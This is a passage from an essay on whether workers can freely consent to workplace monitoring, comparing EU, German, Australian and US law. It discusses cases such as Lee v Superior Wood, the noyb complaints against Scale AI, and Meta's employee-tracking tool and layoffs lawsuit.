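The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which replaced the Working Party in 2018, took the same position in *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020). It considers fear of a bad outcome enough to make consent doubtful, and it expects the employer to prove that the worker consented freely. It also says that a company can't defend its customers' consent by pointing to a competitor's equivalent service, because their freedom would then depend on what other firms do. The same reasoning would apply to a warehouse that defended its packers' consent by saying they could work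 elsewhere.

The Board accepts employee consent in exceptional circumstances, when employees face no adverse consequences whether they agree or refuse. In its example, a film crew is coming to an office, and the employer asks the staff who sit in the filming area whether they agree to appear in the background. Employees who refuse get equivalent desks elsewhere in the building during filming and are not penalised.

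Consent can be valid here partly because the filming is brief and unrelated to job performance. Consent to a fingerprint clock might also be valid if employees could use an equally quick PIN instead and managers ignored who chose which. An optional activity tracker would be harder to defend, since a manager who compares scores will soon notice who has no score.

However, the exception doesn't account for how awkward it can be to refuse. The EDPB worries that employees will feel pressure to agree, but it judges the exceptional cases by the consequences of refusing. In Sommers and Bohns's phone experiments, most students still handed over their phones after hearing that they could refuse and keep their payment. Some office workers might likewise agree to appear in the film because refusing would feel awkward.

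The two documents also leave some doubt about whether employers may reward consent. The Working Party wanted "no consequences at all" to follow from accepting or rejecting the employer's request, which would rule out a bonus for enrolling in a fingerprint scheme. The EDPB refers only to adverse consequences and notes that the GDPR doesn't forbid all incentives. In one of its examples, a shopper who stops sharing her preferences loses personalised discounts but still gets the general ones, which the EDPB does not count as a detriment. A worker who turns down a bonus and keeps her normal pay is in a similar position. But if a worker who is behind on her rent accepts the bonus, her employer would struggle to prove that she chose freely.

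Health data gets the strictest treatment. The Working Party thought it highly unlikely that employees could validly consent to an employer tracking their health through wearable devices. It considered such tracking unlawful even if an outside firm collected the data and reported only overall trends, because even in a company of more than a thousand people, the employer could still work out who had high blood pressure. An employer could give employees fitness trackers as gifts, but only the employees should see their health data.

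### Germany's more permissive test

German law is more open to employee consent. Under section 26(2) of the Federal Data Protection Act, anyone judging whether an employee consented freely must consider how dependent she is and the circumstances in which she agreed. Her consent may be free, for example, if it brings her a legal or economic advantage or if she and the employer have the same interests. She normally has to consent in writing or electronically, and the employer must tell her the purpose of the data processing and her right to withdraw consent. The same test applies to biometric data, but her consent must expressly mention it.

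When the German government proposed this rule in 2017, its examples of an advantage were a workplace health programme and permission to use the employer's computers privately. Its examples of shared interests were a birthday list and staff photos on an internal website. The government also thought people were usually under more pressure before they had an employment contract than afterwards. Most theories of coercion imply the opposite, because an applicant usually counts as receiving an offer rather than a threat.

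Private computer use shows how the German test could apply to monitoring. Suppose an employer lets staff send private emails from their work accounts if they consent to security software scanning them. An employee who refuses keeps her job and uses her own phone instead. She loses a perk, which might count against the employer under the Working Party's wording, but it seems reasonable to say she had a choice.

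The word "advantage" is the weak point in section 26(2) because, like "threat" and "offer", it needs a baseline. A supervisor could argue that keeping one's job is an economic advantage. The government's examples don't support that reading, since in each one the employee gains something beyond the job she already has. German courts also can't use section 26(2) to lower the GDPR's standard. Article 88 lets countries adopt more specific employment rules, by law or collective agreement, but those rules must protect workers' rights.

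### What regulators have done

In July 2019 the Greek regulator fined PwC Business Solutions, a Greek company in the accounting group, €150,000 over its use of employee consent and gave it three months to correct its practices. PwC had other possible legal grounds for much of what it did with staff data, such as carrying out employment contracts and meeting legal duties. The regulator objected that asking for consent gave employees the false impression that they had a choice, when the company was relying on grounds it hadn't told them about. PwC had also asked staff to sign a statement that the data it held was relevant and appropriate, which the regulator saw as shifting the burden of compliance onto employees.

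A consent form can do harm even when the employer could lawfully have used the data without it. A worker who believes her signature authorises the use may think she can stop it by withdrawing consent. She may also not look for the real justification, which she would need to challenge.

The Dutch fingerprint case is closer to the packer's case. In April 2020 the Dutch regulator announced a €725,000 fine for an unnamed company that had scanned employees' fingerprints to record attendance. The company could not show that staff had given explicit consent, and employees had felt obliged to take part. Dutch law also allows biometric identification where it is necessary for authentication or security, but the regulator found that recording attendance didn't meet that standard. A nuclear power station might need fingerprint access, but an ordinary employer can usually check attendance with a badge.

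The British case against Serco Leisure shows that employees' difficulty in refusing can count against an employer even when it doesn't rely on consent. Serco used face and fingerprint scans to record the attendance of more than 2,000 employees at 38 leisure centres. It relied on its contracts with staff and its legitimate interests, and on the employment law exception for biometric data. It argued that manual sign-in was open to mistakes and abuse. In February 2024 the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, ordered Serco and associated trusts to stop the scans. Serco hadn't shown that cards or fobs would be inadequate, and had presented the scans as a requirement for getting paid. The regulator thought employees were unlikely to feel able to refuse. It gave the organisations three months to destroy any biometric data they had no legal duty to keep.

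In 2025, Italy's regulator fined a school in Tropea €4,000 for using administrative staff's fingerprints to record attendance. It held that their consent could not provide the missing legal basis because of the imbalance between employer and employee. It also fined a public agricultural agency in Calabria €50,000 that year for checking the location of employees who were working from home.

These fines are small compared with the sums in Illinois, but European regulators can also order an employer to stop scanning altogether. In Illinois, an employer with a properly signed release can usually continue.

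### The complaints against Scale AI

A pending dispute raises these questions for freelancers who train AI systems. On 27 October 2026, the Vienna-based privacy organisation noyb filed five complaints against the American company Scale AI in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. Scale runs Outlier, a platform on which more than 900,000 freelancers write prompts and rank chatbots' answers. In *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026), noyb alleges that Scale tracks these freelancers invasively and forces them to undergo biometric checks if they want to earn money.

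Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report, says the complaints describe up to 19 trackers that follow people as they work. According to the complaints, the tracking includes keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. Researchers found they could reconstruct a video of a whole work session from the resulting file. Workers must also send identity documents and a video of their face to Persona, a verification firm.

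No regulator has ruled on the complaints. *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Scale calls the allegations unfounded and says its practices require contributors' consent. Yet Scale's own documents mostly rely on a different basis. Its *Privacy Policy* (Scale AI, 2025) gives legitimate interests as the basis for identity checks that measure contributors' faces. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) describes an August 2026 notice about a separate tool that takes screen images roughly once a minute. In the notice, Scale says it does not rely on GDPR consent for this monitoring. Contributors who refuse can stay on Outlier but can't do paid work on projects that require the tool.

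Each practice raises a different legal problem:

- **Screen images.** Scale can argue that its interests outweigh the workers'. It says that monitoring prevents fraud, protects clients' confidentiality and ensures accurate payment. The Working Party thought it very unlikely that an employer could justify software that logged keystrokes and captured screens of people working remotely, and it meant its opinion to cover freelancers too.
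- **Face checks.** Legitimate interests can't satisfy Article 9 if the checks use biometric data to identify people. Scale would also need an exception, and explicit consent is a doubtful one if a worker must pass the check to earn anything. The policy mentions an alternative to the face check, but only "under certain circumstances".
- **Trackers.** Separate EU rules on electronic privacy generally require consent before a company reads or stores information on someone's device, unless the service needs it. According to the EDPB, that consent isn't free if people must accept the tracking to use the service.

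Rejecting consent can amount to a ban. If the law requires consent for an advertising tracker and a worker can't freely give it, the platform has no other legal basis for using it. The Working Party anticipated this difficulty in 2017, when it asked legislators to create an exception for devices that employers issue to staff. The exception would make it easier to secure a company laptop, but it wouldn't cover a freelancer's own computer.

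The outcome may also vary by country. Rijo explains that Scale has no main establishment in the EU, so no single regulator takes the lead.

### An objection but no veto

For most other monitoring, employers turn to legitimate interests when they can't use consent. They must identify a lawful and real interest, show that the monitoring is necessary to pursue it, and check that workers' interests and rights don't outweigh it. In its *Guidelines 1/2024* (2024) on legitimate interests, the EDPB warns against choosing this basis automatically, but says companies needn't treat it as a last resort.

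The Working Party applied this test to several kinds of monitoring.

| Monitoring | Working Party's conclusion | Main reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Recording who enters a secure server room | Can be lawful | Staff must know, and the employer can't use the records to judge performance |
| Inspecting and logging all staff internet traffic for security | Disproportionate | The employer should first look for less invasive measures |
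| Logging a home worker's keystrokes and capturing her screen | Disproportionate | It is excessive for the security risks of remote work |
| Filming drivers in the cab and saving clips after sudden braking | Drivers' rights prevail | Other safety systems may prevent accidents with less intrusion |

An employer might justify the camera on safety grounds rather than the driver's consent. Safety is a legitimate aim, but the employer must still look for a less intrusive way to achieve it. A drowsiness alarm that saves no clips would be much easier to defend.

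The worker can then object. Under the 1995 law that the GDPR replaced, she needed compelling reasons. Under the GDPR, her reasons need only relate to her particular situation, and the employer must stop unless it can show compelling grounds that override them. A home worker might object to screenshots because she uses the same computer to message her doctor. An employee who simply dislikes being watched may have weak grounds for objecting, but if she had consented, she could withdraw her consent without giving a reason.

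The regulators think workers are better protected when an employer has to explain why he needs the data and why a less intrusive method won't work than when he can rely on signed forms. In the hypothetical warehouse where 95 of 100 packers signed to keep their jobs, the consent rate would be irrelevant, and compulsory scanning would be harder to justify because a PIN worked just as well. The EDPB adds that even valid consent doesn't excuse an employer from the GDPR's rules on necessity and fairness.

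Germany's Federal Labour Court has defended the opposing view, that workers should be able to decide for themselves. In 2015 it ruled on the case of a man who had agreed in writing to appear in his employer's promotional film and, after leaving the company, wanted it taken down. The court held that employees keep the right to decide about their own data when they take a job, and that his consent was valid. It also held that he needed a good reason to withdraw it, which would be hard to reconcile with the GDPR. His case resembles the Board's film crew example, so the court and the Board may disagree less about easy cases than about the starting presumption. The court assumed that a worker could decide freely unless something suggested otherwise, while the Board assumes that she can't unless the employer proves it.

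The presumption against consent seems right for monitoring, because the employer knows what happened to people who refused and an individual worker usually doesn't. It still allows a packer who keeps losing her badge to consent to a replacement for it, provided that her colleagues can keep theirs. But critics are right that a balancing test is a poor substitute for asking workers. The employer carries out the test itself, and a regulator will often see the result only after someone complains. Regulators can't check many such decisions, and algorithmic management influences the work of 42.3% of workers in the EU, according to Eurofound survey figures cited in a report on workers' data rights by the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation.

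As a partial remedy, the Working Party recommended that employers involve a representative sample of staff in assessing whether monitoring is necessary. Baker McKenzie (2026), a law firm, reports that the British government has now opened a consultation on whether workplace monitoring needs more regulation, and that the benefits of engaging with workers are a key theme.

A proposed change to EU law would instead reduce the need for consent. *Everywhere at Once*, a Wolters Kluwer article that criticises the Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal for not protecting workers, describes a new exception to the ban on using biometric data. The exception would let a company confirm someone's identity if that person alone controlled the biometric data or the means of checking it. A fingerprint template that never left the packer's phone might qualify, but one in the warehouse's central database would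 not. The company would still need a lawful basis for the check, and if it relied on legitimate interests, it could require the scan without her consent.

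## What happens to a worker who refuses?

In some legal systems a worker who refuses monitoring has a good chance of keeping her job or winning compensation, while in others her employer can fire her the same day. The consequences of refusing are therefore a practical test of whether consent is voluntary. Most people sign, so few refusals reach a court. One of the best-documented refusals took place at an Australian sawmill.

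### A fingerprint scanner in Queensland

Jeremy Lee was a casual general hand at Superior Wood, a company with about 150 employees. In October 2017, the company announced that staff would have to register their fingerprints and scan in and out of every shift. Lee went to the registration meeting but declined to give his fingerprint, and kept signing the paper attendance book. He feared the company couldn't control who else obtained his biometric data. The company told him the scanners were going ahead and that "he had a decision to make". It gave him a letter from the scanner's supplier, then three warnings, and dismissed him on 12 February 2018.

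Lee claimed unfair dismissal before the Fair Work Commission, Australia's national employment tribunal, and lost. The first commissioner to hear the case agreed that he was entitled to withhold his consent. But she thought that doing so breached a fair and reasonable policy, which gave the company a valid reason to dismiss him.

A three-member appeal panel, the Full Bench, reversed her decision in May 2019. The Fair Work Commission's *Jeremy Lee v Superior Wood Pty Ltd* (2019) sets out the panel's reasoning:

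1. Lee's contract did not include the scanner policy, which the company wrote about three years after he joined. He had to follow it only if the order to do so was lawful and reasonable.
2. Australia's Privacy Act forbids a company to collect sensitive information, including biometric data used for identification, unless the person consents and the company reasonably needs it. This rule already applies when the company asks for the data, because a consent requirement that began only after collection would be meaningless.
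3. Lee had not consented, so the order to scan his finger was unlawful and he could disobey it.

The panel added that if Lee had agreed after the company threatened him with discipline or dismissal, the threat would probably have invalidated his agreement: "It would not have been genuine consent." In the panel's view, a right to consent must include a right to refuse, and ordering a worker to consent takes away both rights.

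The panel did not need this point to decide the case, because Lee never consented. The point is also hard to reconcile with the panel's treatment of his colleagues. The company had told them that they had to register too, yet the panel saw no apparent error in the first commissioner's finding that they had consented by registering. The panel was deciding only whether Lee's dismissal was fair. But if a threat of discipline invalidates consent, many of the other fingerprints in the system were collected with doubtful consent.

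Superior Wood also struggled to show that it needed Lee's fingerprint. Its supplier offered key fobs and swipe cards, and the panel found no evidence that the company had considered them. The company said the scanners would show who was on site in an emergency, but when a fire alarm sounded in January 2018, it checked the paper sheets. The panel did accept the company's argument that, if the order had been lawful, it might have been reasonable to refuse an exception for one worker out of about 400 in the wider group of companies.

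### What Lee won

Lee wanted his job back, but in July 2019 another commissioner refused to reinstate him and instead awarded him A$24,117, the legal maximum, plus a pension contribution. Lee had called the managing director "deceitful, and dishonest" in a tribunal form, and the commissioner thought the two men could no longer trust each other. The Fair Work Commission's *Jeremy Lee v Superior Wood Pty Ltd* (2020) records that a second Full Bench overturned this decision because the commissioner had failed to weigh that Lee had a good work record, was not to blame for his dismissal and was still unemployed.

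Lee's second victory didn't get him his job back either. Mondaq's *When is reinstatement an appropriate remedy for unfair dismissal?* (2020) reports that the Full Bench finally refused reinstatement, citing Lee's unsupported allegations of theft and coercion and his refusal of an unconditional A$25,000 payment from the company. Lee had meanwhile asked a court to quash the ruling that found his dismissal unfair. The judge dismissed that request because later proceedings had overtaken it, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Lee v Fair Work Commission* (2020).

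Lee estimated his lost income at more than A$72,000 after 18 months, about three times his award. Compensation is capped at roughly half a year's pay, so a worker who stays unemployed for longer bears the rest of the loss. Lee's accusations hurt his chances of getting his job back, but reinstatement is rare anyway. Although it is officially the main remedy in Australia, QLS Proctor's *When compensation is not enough* (2021) reports that the Commission ordered it in only 12 of 170 successful claims over nine months. A Queensland packer deciding whether to sign has a right to refuse, but if her employer dismisses her for it, she will probably get a few months' pay, long after her savings have run out.

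*Lee* also protects only a worker who keeps refusing. The Privacy Act largely exempts employee records that an employer already holds. The panel found that this exemption didn't cover fingerprints Superior Wood had yet to collect. But once a worker gives in and scans her finger, the Act no longer regulates how her employer uses or discloses the record for employment purposes. The consent rule applies only to sensitive information, so an employer who just counts keystrokes doesn't usually need consent under the Act.

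Australian law has changed less since 2019 than the ruling might suggest. Since June 2025 people have been able to sue over serious invasions of privacy, but consent, even if implied, is a defence. Farthing, Sacher and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Surveillance Creep* that employers still tend to justify monitoring by pointing to consent, often in the employment contract, and that this consent is "rarely genuine, free and informed". They cite a 2024 survey of union members in Victoria in which only 1% had been given a chance to opt out of surveillance. The government has promised to require organisations to handle personal information fairly and reasonably, whether or not the person appears to have agreed. This would help Lee's colleagues, who scanned their fingers, as well as people who refuse.

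### The American default

Lee would probably have had no claim in most of the United States. Employment there is usually "at will", which means an employer may dismiss someone for any reason or none, unless a statute, a contract or a union agreement forbids it. Montana is the only state that generally requires good cause for dismissal after a probationary period. In other states, an employer can normally announce a new monitoring tool and fire anyone who objects. Employers may allow exceptions, as Meta did with its short breaks from tracking, but they seldom have to.

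A worker who agrees to monitoring to keep her job loses much of her ability to sue. Her consent defeats the main privacy claim against an employer, "intrusion upon seclusion", which covers deliberate intrusions into someone's private affairs that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. The federal wiretap law, the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, forbids intercepting calls and emails unless one party to the conversation has consented. *Employee Privacy in the Age of AI Monitoring*, by Adem, Mitchell and Pontious, describes further exceptions for monitoring on the employer's own systems and in the ordinary course of business.

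American courts considered the argument from *Lee* long before AI monitoring, in disputes over drug tests. In *Jennings v. Minco Technology Labs* (1989), a Texas employee argued that she could not freely consent to urine tests because she needed the job. The appeal court rejected this, reasoning that contract law can't have one rule for the rich and another for the poor. It worried that anyone short of money could otherwise escape their agreements. The Australian panel avoided that difficulty because it looked at the employer's threat instead of the worker's need.

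Not every American court has been so strict. In *Borse v. Piece Goods Shop* (1992), a shop fired a sales clerk who refused to sign a form consenting to drug tests and searches of her belongings. A federal appeals court predicted that Pennsylvania would let her sue if the tests or searches would have invaded her privacy in a substantial and highly offensive way. This exception might help someone who refuses a webcam in her bedroom, but it would be much less help to a packer who refuses a fingerprint clock, because most judges would probably not find the clock highly offensive.

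Courts also limit how far a worker's consent extends. In *Watkins v. L.M. Berry* (1983), an employee knew that her company listened to sales calls, and a supervisor heard her discussing a job interview with a friend. The court held that agreeing to have sales calls monitored did not mean agreeing to have personal calls monitored. In *Stengart* (2010), which Adem and colleagues also discuss, New Jersey's highest court protected an employee's emails to her lawyer on a company laptop because the monitoring policy was ambiguous. Both employees benefited from the limits of what they had been told, so an employer can often avoid the problem by writing a clearer and broader policy. Such a policy does not make employees any freer to refuse monitoring.

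### Notice in New York

New York's monitoring law requires employers to give workers written notice and get their acknowledgement, but not their permission. Employers must also post the notice where staff can see it. The notice only has to warn that the employer may monitor calls, email and internet use at any time and by any lawful means. It doesn't have to name the software or explain what a manager will do with the results. The state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $500 for a first violation, rising to $3,000 for the third and later ones.

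The law has no rule for an employee who refuses to acknowledge the notice, so under at-will employment her employer can generally fire her. Notice still has some value, since an employee who knows about the monitoring can message her doctor from her own phone.

An older section of New York's labour law bars most private employers from requiring fingerprinting as a condition of getting or keeping a job, unless another law provides for it. The packer with the noon deadline would therefore have had a right to refuse in New York that she lacked in Illinois, but that right would not extend to software that reads her emails.

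### Colorado's divided rule

Colorado lets employers insist on biometric consent for some purposes and protects workers who refuse it for others. The rule comes from the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1130* (2024), in force since 1 July 2025. An employer may make consent a condition of employment only in order to:

- control access to secure places, equipment and software
- record the start and end of the full working day, and breaks of more than 30 minutes
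- improve or monitor workplace safety or security
- improve or monitor public safety or security in an emergency or crisis.

For any other purpose, the employer needs consent. It may not make that consent a condition of employment or retaliate against an employee or applicant who refuses. The law also covers contractors and interns. Even for the first purpose, an employer may not get consent to keep biometric data that it uses to track employees' current location or the time they spend in an application.

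In Colorado, a warehouse can fire a packer for refusing to give her fingerprint for its time clock, but it cannot fire her for refusing to let a camera recognise her face and record how fast she works. Her freedom to refuse therefore depends on the employer's purpose. This rule is more precise than Illinois's, which lets employers require a signed release as a condition of employment whatever the purpose.

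Under the Colorado law, consent for the four listed purposes is also "considered to be freely given and valid" if it meets the state's general definition. Legislators may have had good reasons to let employers require a fingerprint scan at the door of a laboratory, but they could have permitted the scan without consent. Instead, they called the worker's agreement free even though she can lose her job for withholding it. The panel in *Lee* reached the opposite conclusion, and the legislators did not answer its argument.

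The protection for refusing also has gaps. "Workplace safety or security" could cover many uses, such as a camera that identifies drivers and watches them for drowsiness. A separate clause allows uses that match an employee's reasonable expectations based on her role or her job description, which the employer writes. Thompson Hine's *Colorado Adds Biometric Data Requirements to Privacy Law* notes that individuals can't sue under the amendment, so a worker whose employer retaliates must rely on public officials or find another legal claim.

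Lawyers disagree less about consent than about the law's other duties. Argento, Gordon and colleagues, who advise employers, say that employers must at least obtain consent and adopt a biometric policy. SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, points out that many of the other duties protect "consumers", which Colorado's privacy law defines to exclude employees and job applicants. So an employer could argue that those duties don't apply to its staff.

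### Medical and religious objections

An American worker with a medical or religious reason for refusing has stronger protection than one who simply values her privacy. A New Jersey lawsuit shows how such a claim can arise. According to Tech Times UK's *Remote Employee Fired After Refusing To Be Photographed by an AI Tool* (2026), Glennis Von Sander-Timinski alleges that Sutherland Healthcare Solutions, where she had worked remotely since 2018, told her in August 2026 that it would introduce Sentinel AI. The software would photograph her through her webcam about every three minutes, or roughly 160 times a day.

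She says she objected because the added pressure could trigger her lupus, an autoimmune disease. Her doctor wrote that the monitoring was worsening her anxiety and causing flare-ups, and asked the company to make it intermittent or less frequent. By her account, the company told her to accept the monitoring, come to an office a six-hour round trip away, or lose her job. It dismissed her on 8 September. These are allegations, and the company may dispute the facts and the medical claim.

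Her lawyers argue that Sutherland failed to offer a reasonable accommodation, a change to the job that lets a disabled person do it. New Jersey law requires one unless it would cause the employer undue hardship, and federal law has a similar rule for employers with at least 15 staff. The employer must also discuss possible solutions with the employee. If her account is accurate, the argument is promising, because her doctor asked for fewer photographs, not an end to monitoring. The company might reply that frequent checks protect confidential records, but it would then have to explain why less frequent checks wouldn't be enough.

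Religious objections can succeed too. Beverly Butcher, a West Virginia coal miner with 37 years' service, believed that using his employer's hand scanner would associate him with the Mark of the Beast in the Book of Revelation. The company, Consol Energy, gave him a letter in which the scanner's maker said that the Mark concerned only the right hand and the forehead. Consol offered to let him scan his left hand, but he retired instead. It had already let two workers with injured hands type a number on a keypad, at no extra cost. A federal appeals court upheld a jury verdict for Butcher in 2017, and he received more than half a million dollars in lost pay and damages. In 2023 the US Supreme Court made religious claims easier to win when it ruled in *Groff v. DeJoy* that an employer can refuse an accommodation only if it shows that granting it would substantially burden its business.

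However, accommodation gives a worker an exception for a particular reason, not a general right to refuse. Lee objected because he wanted to control his biometric data, which is neither a disability nor usually a religious belief. An employer may also choose a different accommodation from the one the worker requests, if it is effective. And to get any accommodation, a worker has to disclose something private. This would have been a problem for the autistic participant in Chowdhary and colleagues' study of Amellio, who didn't want his manager to learn of his condition. Even if a worker wins an exception, her colleagues' cameras stay on, because nobody has decided whether the software was justified.

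A remote worker in the Netherlands successfully challenged his dismissal without having a medical reason for his refusal. *Staffer fired for refusing to keep his webcam on wins $73,000 payout* (Hearing, 2022) reports that the Florida software firm Chetu dismissed him for refusing to keep his camera on, and that a Dutch court found that the demand violated his human rights. The company had wanted his webcam on and his screen shared throughout the working day during a training programme. As TechRadar points out, an employer in Florida can end a contract without notice or a reason.

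### The cost of refusal compared

The table compares the usual position of a worker without a medical or religious objection. Employment laws vary between EU countries, and union agreements can improve a worker's position in the United States.

| Place and type of monitoring | May the employer require consent? | Must it offer an alternative? | May it dismiss her for refusing? | May she withdraw consent? |
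|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, biometric data | No, on the reasoning in *Lee* | Not automatically, but ignoring alternatives weakens its case | Not fairly, if the order was unlawful | Probably for future scans, but the Privacy Act largely exempts stored records |
| EU, most monitoring | No, forced consent is invalid | Often, if a less intrusive method would work | Depends on national law and on whether the monitoring is lawful | Yes, at any time |
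| Illinois, biometric data | Yes | No | Usually | The Act gives her no protection if she does |
| Colorado, four listed biometric purposes | Yes | No | Usually | The amendment has no rule for employees |
| Colorado, most other biometric uses | No | Not expressly | No | The amendment has no rule for employees |
| New York, email, phone and internet | It needs only an acknowledgement | No | Usually | She has given no consent to withdraw |
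| Most other monitoring in the US | Yes | No | Usually | Yes, but she may lose her job |

Rules against dismissal protect a worker less than they appear to if she goes unpaid while she enforces them. The Dutch worker and Lee both won, but neither could know that he would when he refused. A worker with rent due next week may reasonably sign even where the law protects her right to refuse.

An employer could reduce this pressure by leaving the worker on the old system until someone independent has settled the dispute. Superior Wood kept using paper attendance sheets for about four months after it fired Lee, so he could have gone on signing them for at least that long at almost no cost to the company.

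## What does AI change about what a worker agrees to?

Even a worker who could refuse monitoring without penalty would need to know what she was agreeing to. A fingerprint clock is easy to explain to a packer because it compares two fingerprint templates and records a time. AI monitoring is harder to describe in advance because an employer can run new software over old recordings and learn things that neither side anticipated when the worker signed. Her consent can therefore be uninformed, or not specific to a purpose as the GDPR requires, even when nobody pressures her.

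### What typing can reveal

An office worker who agrees to keystroke logging as a measure of effort also hands over data that can be used for a rough neurological test. In 2016, Luca Giancardo and colleagues measured how long people held down each key as they typed, comparing 42 people in the early stages of Parkinson's disease with 43 who didn't have it. Their program gave each person a score based on these timings, and in about 81% of the possible pairings of a patient with a healthy person, the patient scored higher.

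An employer would get little of use from such a test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten people in a workforce of 10,000 have early Parkinson's, and that a program flags eight of them but also 20% of everyone else. It would flag 2,006 people, of whom 1,998 would not have the disease. The program could harm a worker by exposing a real illness or by wrongly flagging her as ill.

Employers have shown more interest in predicting union activity. In 2020 journalists revealed that Whole Foods, the grocery chain owned by Amazon, was scoring its stores on the risk that staff would unionise. The score combined more than two dozen measures, including staff turnover, racial diversity and the distance to the nearest union. The company scored stores rather than individuals, but it did so without asking anyone what they thought of unions. Employers could also use message logs to make guesses about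 individuals, for example if several colleagues who had never written to each other suddenly began to do so after work. Wilneida Negrón of Coworker, quoted by Fortune (2026), describes employers building "dossiers" that they can use to punish workers or try to predict their behaviour. She thinks the workers with the least power are often the first to face the most intrusive data collection.

An employer can list the data it collects on a consent form, but not everything the data will reveal, since that depends partly on methods nobody has invented yet. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that data revealing sensitive facts indirectly gets the same special protection as data that contains them explicitly. The ruling restricts what an employer may do with a guess about a worker's health, but it doesn't help the worker foresee that guess when she signs.

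### Meta's Model Capability Initiative

Meta's plan to train AI on its employees' computer use is the best-documented recent case of workers trying to find out what would happen to their data. In April 2026 the company told its US staff that it was installing a tool, the Model Capability Initiative (MCI), on their computers. The tool would record mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work-related apps and websites, and take occasional snapshots of the screen. Meta wanted the recordings to train AI agents, which still had difficulty using features such as dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts. According to Khaleej Times' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026), a memo told employees that they could help "simply by doing their daily work".

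Meta spokesman Andy Stone also said the company would use the data only to train models, not to assess performance. He added that safeguards protected "sensitive content", but didn't explain which data the tool would leave out.

Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reports that employees asked in internal discussions how Meta would avoid capturing users' personal information, or their own health and financial data, when the tool could monitor their activity in Gmail. Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, replied that Gmail was an approved context and that anyone with concerns might do best not to check personal email at work. When asked what kind of privacy review the project had been through, he answered "the usual kind?" He told an employee who asked about opting out that there was "no opt out on your work provided laptop". Meta left its European staff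 out of the programme, which Platformer attributes to privacy law and worker protections there.

Meta therefore didn't rely on consent. The exchange also suggests that a willing employee could have learned little before agreeing. Many of these people build data systems for a living and could have followed a technical answer, but the answers they got were vague.

A petition against MCI had more than 1,500 signatures by early June and later passed 1,800. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reports that employees worried about the tool recording passwords, immigration documents and credit card details. Some feared they were training their own replacements. That fear was reasonable, because Bosworth had described a future in which agents "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review them. Their fear also shows why the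 purpose of monitoring matters to consent. A programmer might let her employer log her keystrokes to catch intruders but object to its using the same log to train a system that could do her job.

In June, Meta partly relented and let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption (Toohey, 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*, citing a BBC report). Hale (2026), in *We have heard your concerns*, thought Meta unlikely to grant every request. The petitioners wanted the company to scrap MCI. Pausing gives an employee control over moments she can foresee, such as opening her bank account, but it is less useful when a friend's message about a miscarriage appears on her screen without warning.

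### The exposure

Later that month a Meta engineer found that people across the company could open data MCI had collected. eWeek's *Meta Halts Employee-Tracking Program After Employee Data Exposed* reports Meta's account that staff discovered the problem on 18 June and dealt with it within four hours, but the first fix did not hold. An internal security notice referred to employee data across 45,000 database tables. According to WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*, these included "full prompts and transcriptions, private conversations, people and performance data".

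Meta said it had no indication that employees had improperly accessed the data, and paused the programme while it investigated. Quartz (2026) reports that a source told Reuters the tool was still collecting data from some users on the afternoon of Monday 22 June. Meta rated the incident 2 on a scale from 0 to 5, where 0 is the most serious.

In mid-September the programme was still suspended. Meta said that participation would be optional if the programme resumed. It had not explained how it had used the data, including whether it had trained a model on any of it.

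An employee who had gladly agreed in April would have given Meta permission to train models on her clicks, but not to let colleagues read her conversations. The exposure was a security failure rather than purpose drift, because nobody at Meta is known to have decided to put the data to a new use. The tables also contained performance data, but that doesn't prove drift, since the tool could have captured a performance review that a manager had open on her screen.

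### The layoffs lawsuit

The allegation of purpose drift comes from a separate lawsuit, which 26 current and former employees filed against Meta on 13 July over its decision to lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce. Ortutay and Olson (2026), in *26 Meta employees accuse Mark Zuckerberg of using AI*, report the plaintiffs' claim that Meta used internal AI systems, keystroke and activity data, records of how much each person used AI tools, and algorithmically assisted rankings to help choose whom to dismiss. The plaintiffs had all taken protected leave, such as medical or parental leave, and say these methods counted against people who had been away.

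Wiessner's *Meta employees' lawsuit shows that if AI fires you* describes one alleged method, a productivity score drawn from keystrokes, screen content, emails and browser history. The law firm Holland & Hart describes a plaintiff who says her score for adopting AI dropped after her leave because the system treated her absence as inactivity. If that is right, her health or family circumstances lowered her score without anyone inferring them, and a manager could see the score without knowing why it had dropped.

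Meta denies all this. It says that people, not AI, made the decisions, and one of its human resources directors declared in court that "human business leaders" had used "documented, neutral criteria". Even if the plaintiffs are right about activity data, Meta may not have broken its promise about MCI, because it could have drawn the data from other tools. Meta announced MCI to staff only about four weeks before the layoffs on 20 May, so it would have had little MCI data on most staff by then.

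Judge William Orrick refused on 17 July to halt the layoffs. Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination* reports that he found "serious questions going to the merits" but thought arbitration could remedy most of the harm. He made a possible exception for four plaintiffs on Meta-sponsored visas, who might have to leave the country. The plaintiffs' main difficulty was evidence because, he said, "they were not in the rooms where it happened". Black (2026), in *Wave of the Future*, reports that he added that the arbitration would have to test the credibility of Meta's witnesses. At a further hearing on 24 August, the judge said he was not persuaded on the record that the plaintiffs were likely to win. Miller (2026), in *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration*, adds that he thought their claims, including their request for an independent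 audit of the layoffs, were better suited to arbitration.

The plaintiffs had to agree to arbitration to work at Meta. The process is confidential, so the public may never learn what the arbitrators find about how the company handled the plaintiffs' data.

Whatever the outcome, the case shows a weakness in consent limited to a purpose. An employee who agrees to monitoring "for model training only" usually can't tell whether her employer uses the data for anything else. If she loses her job, she may not know which file a manager consulted first.

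### What nobody can take back

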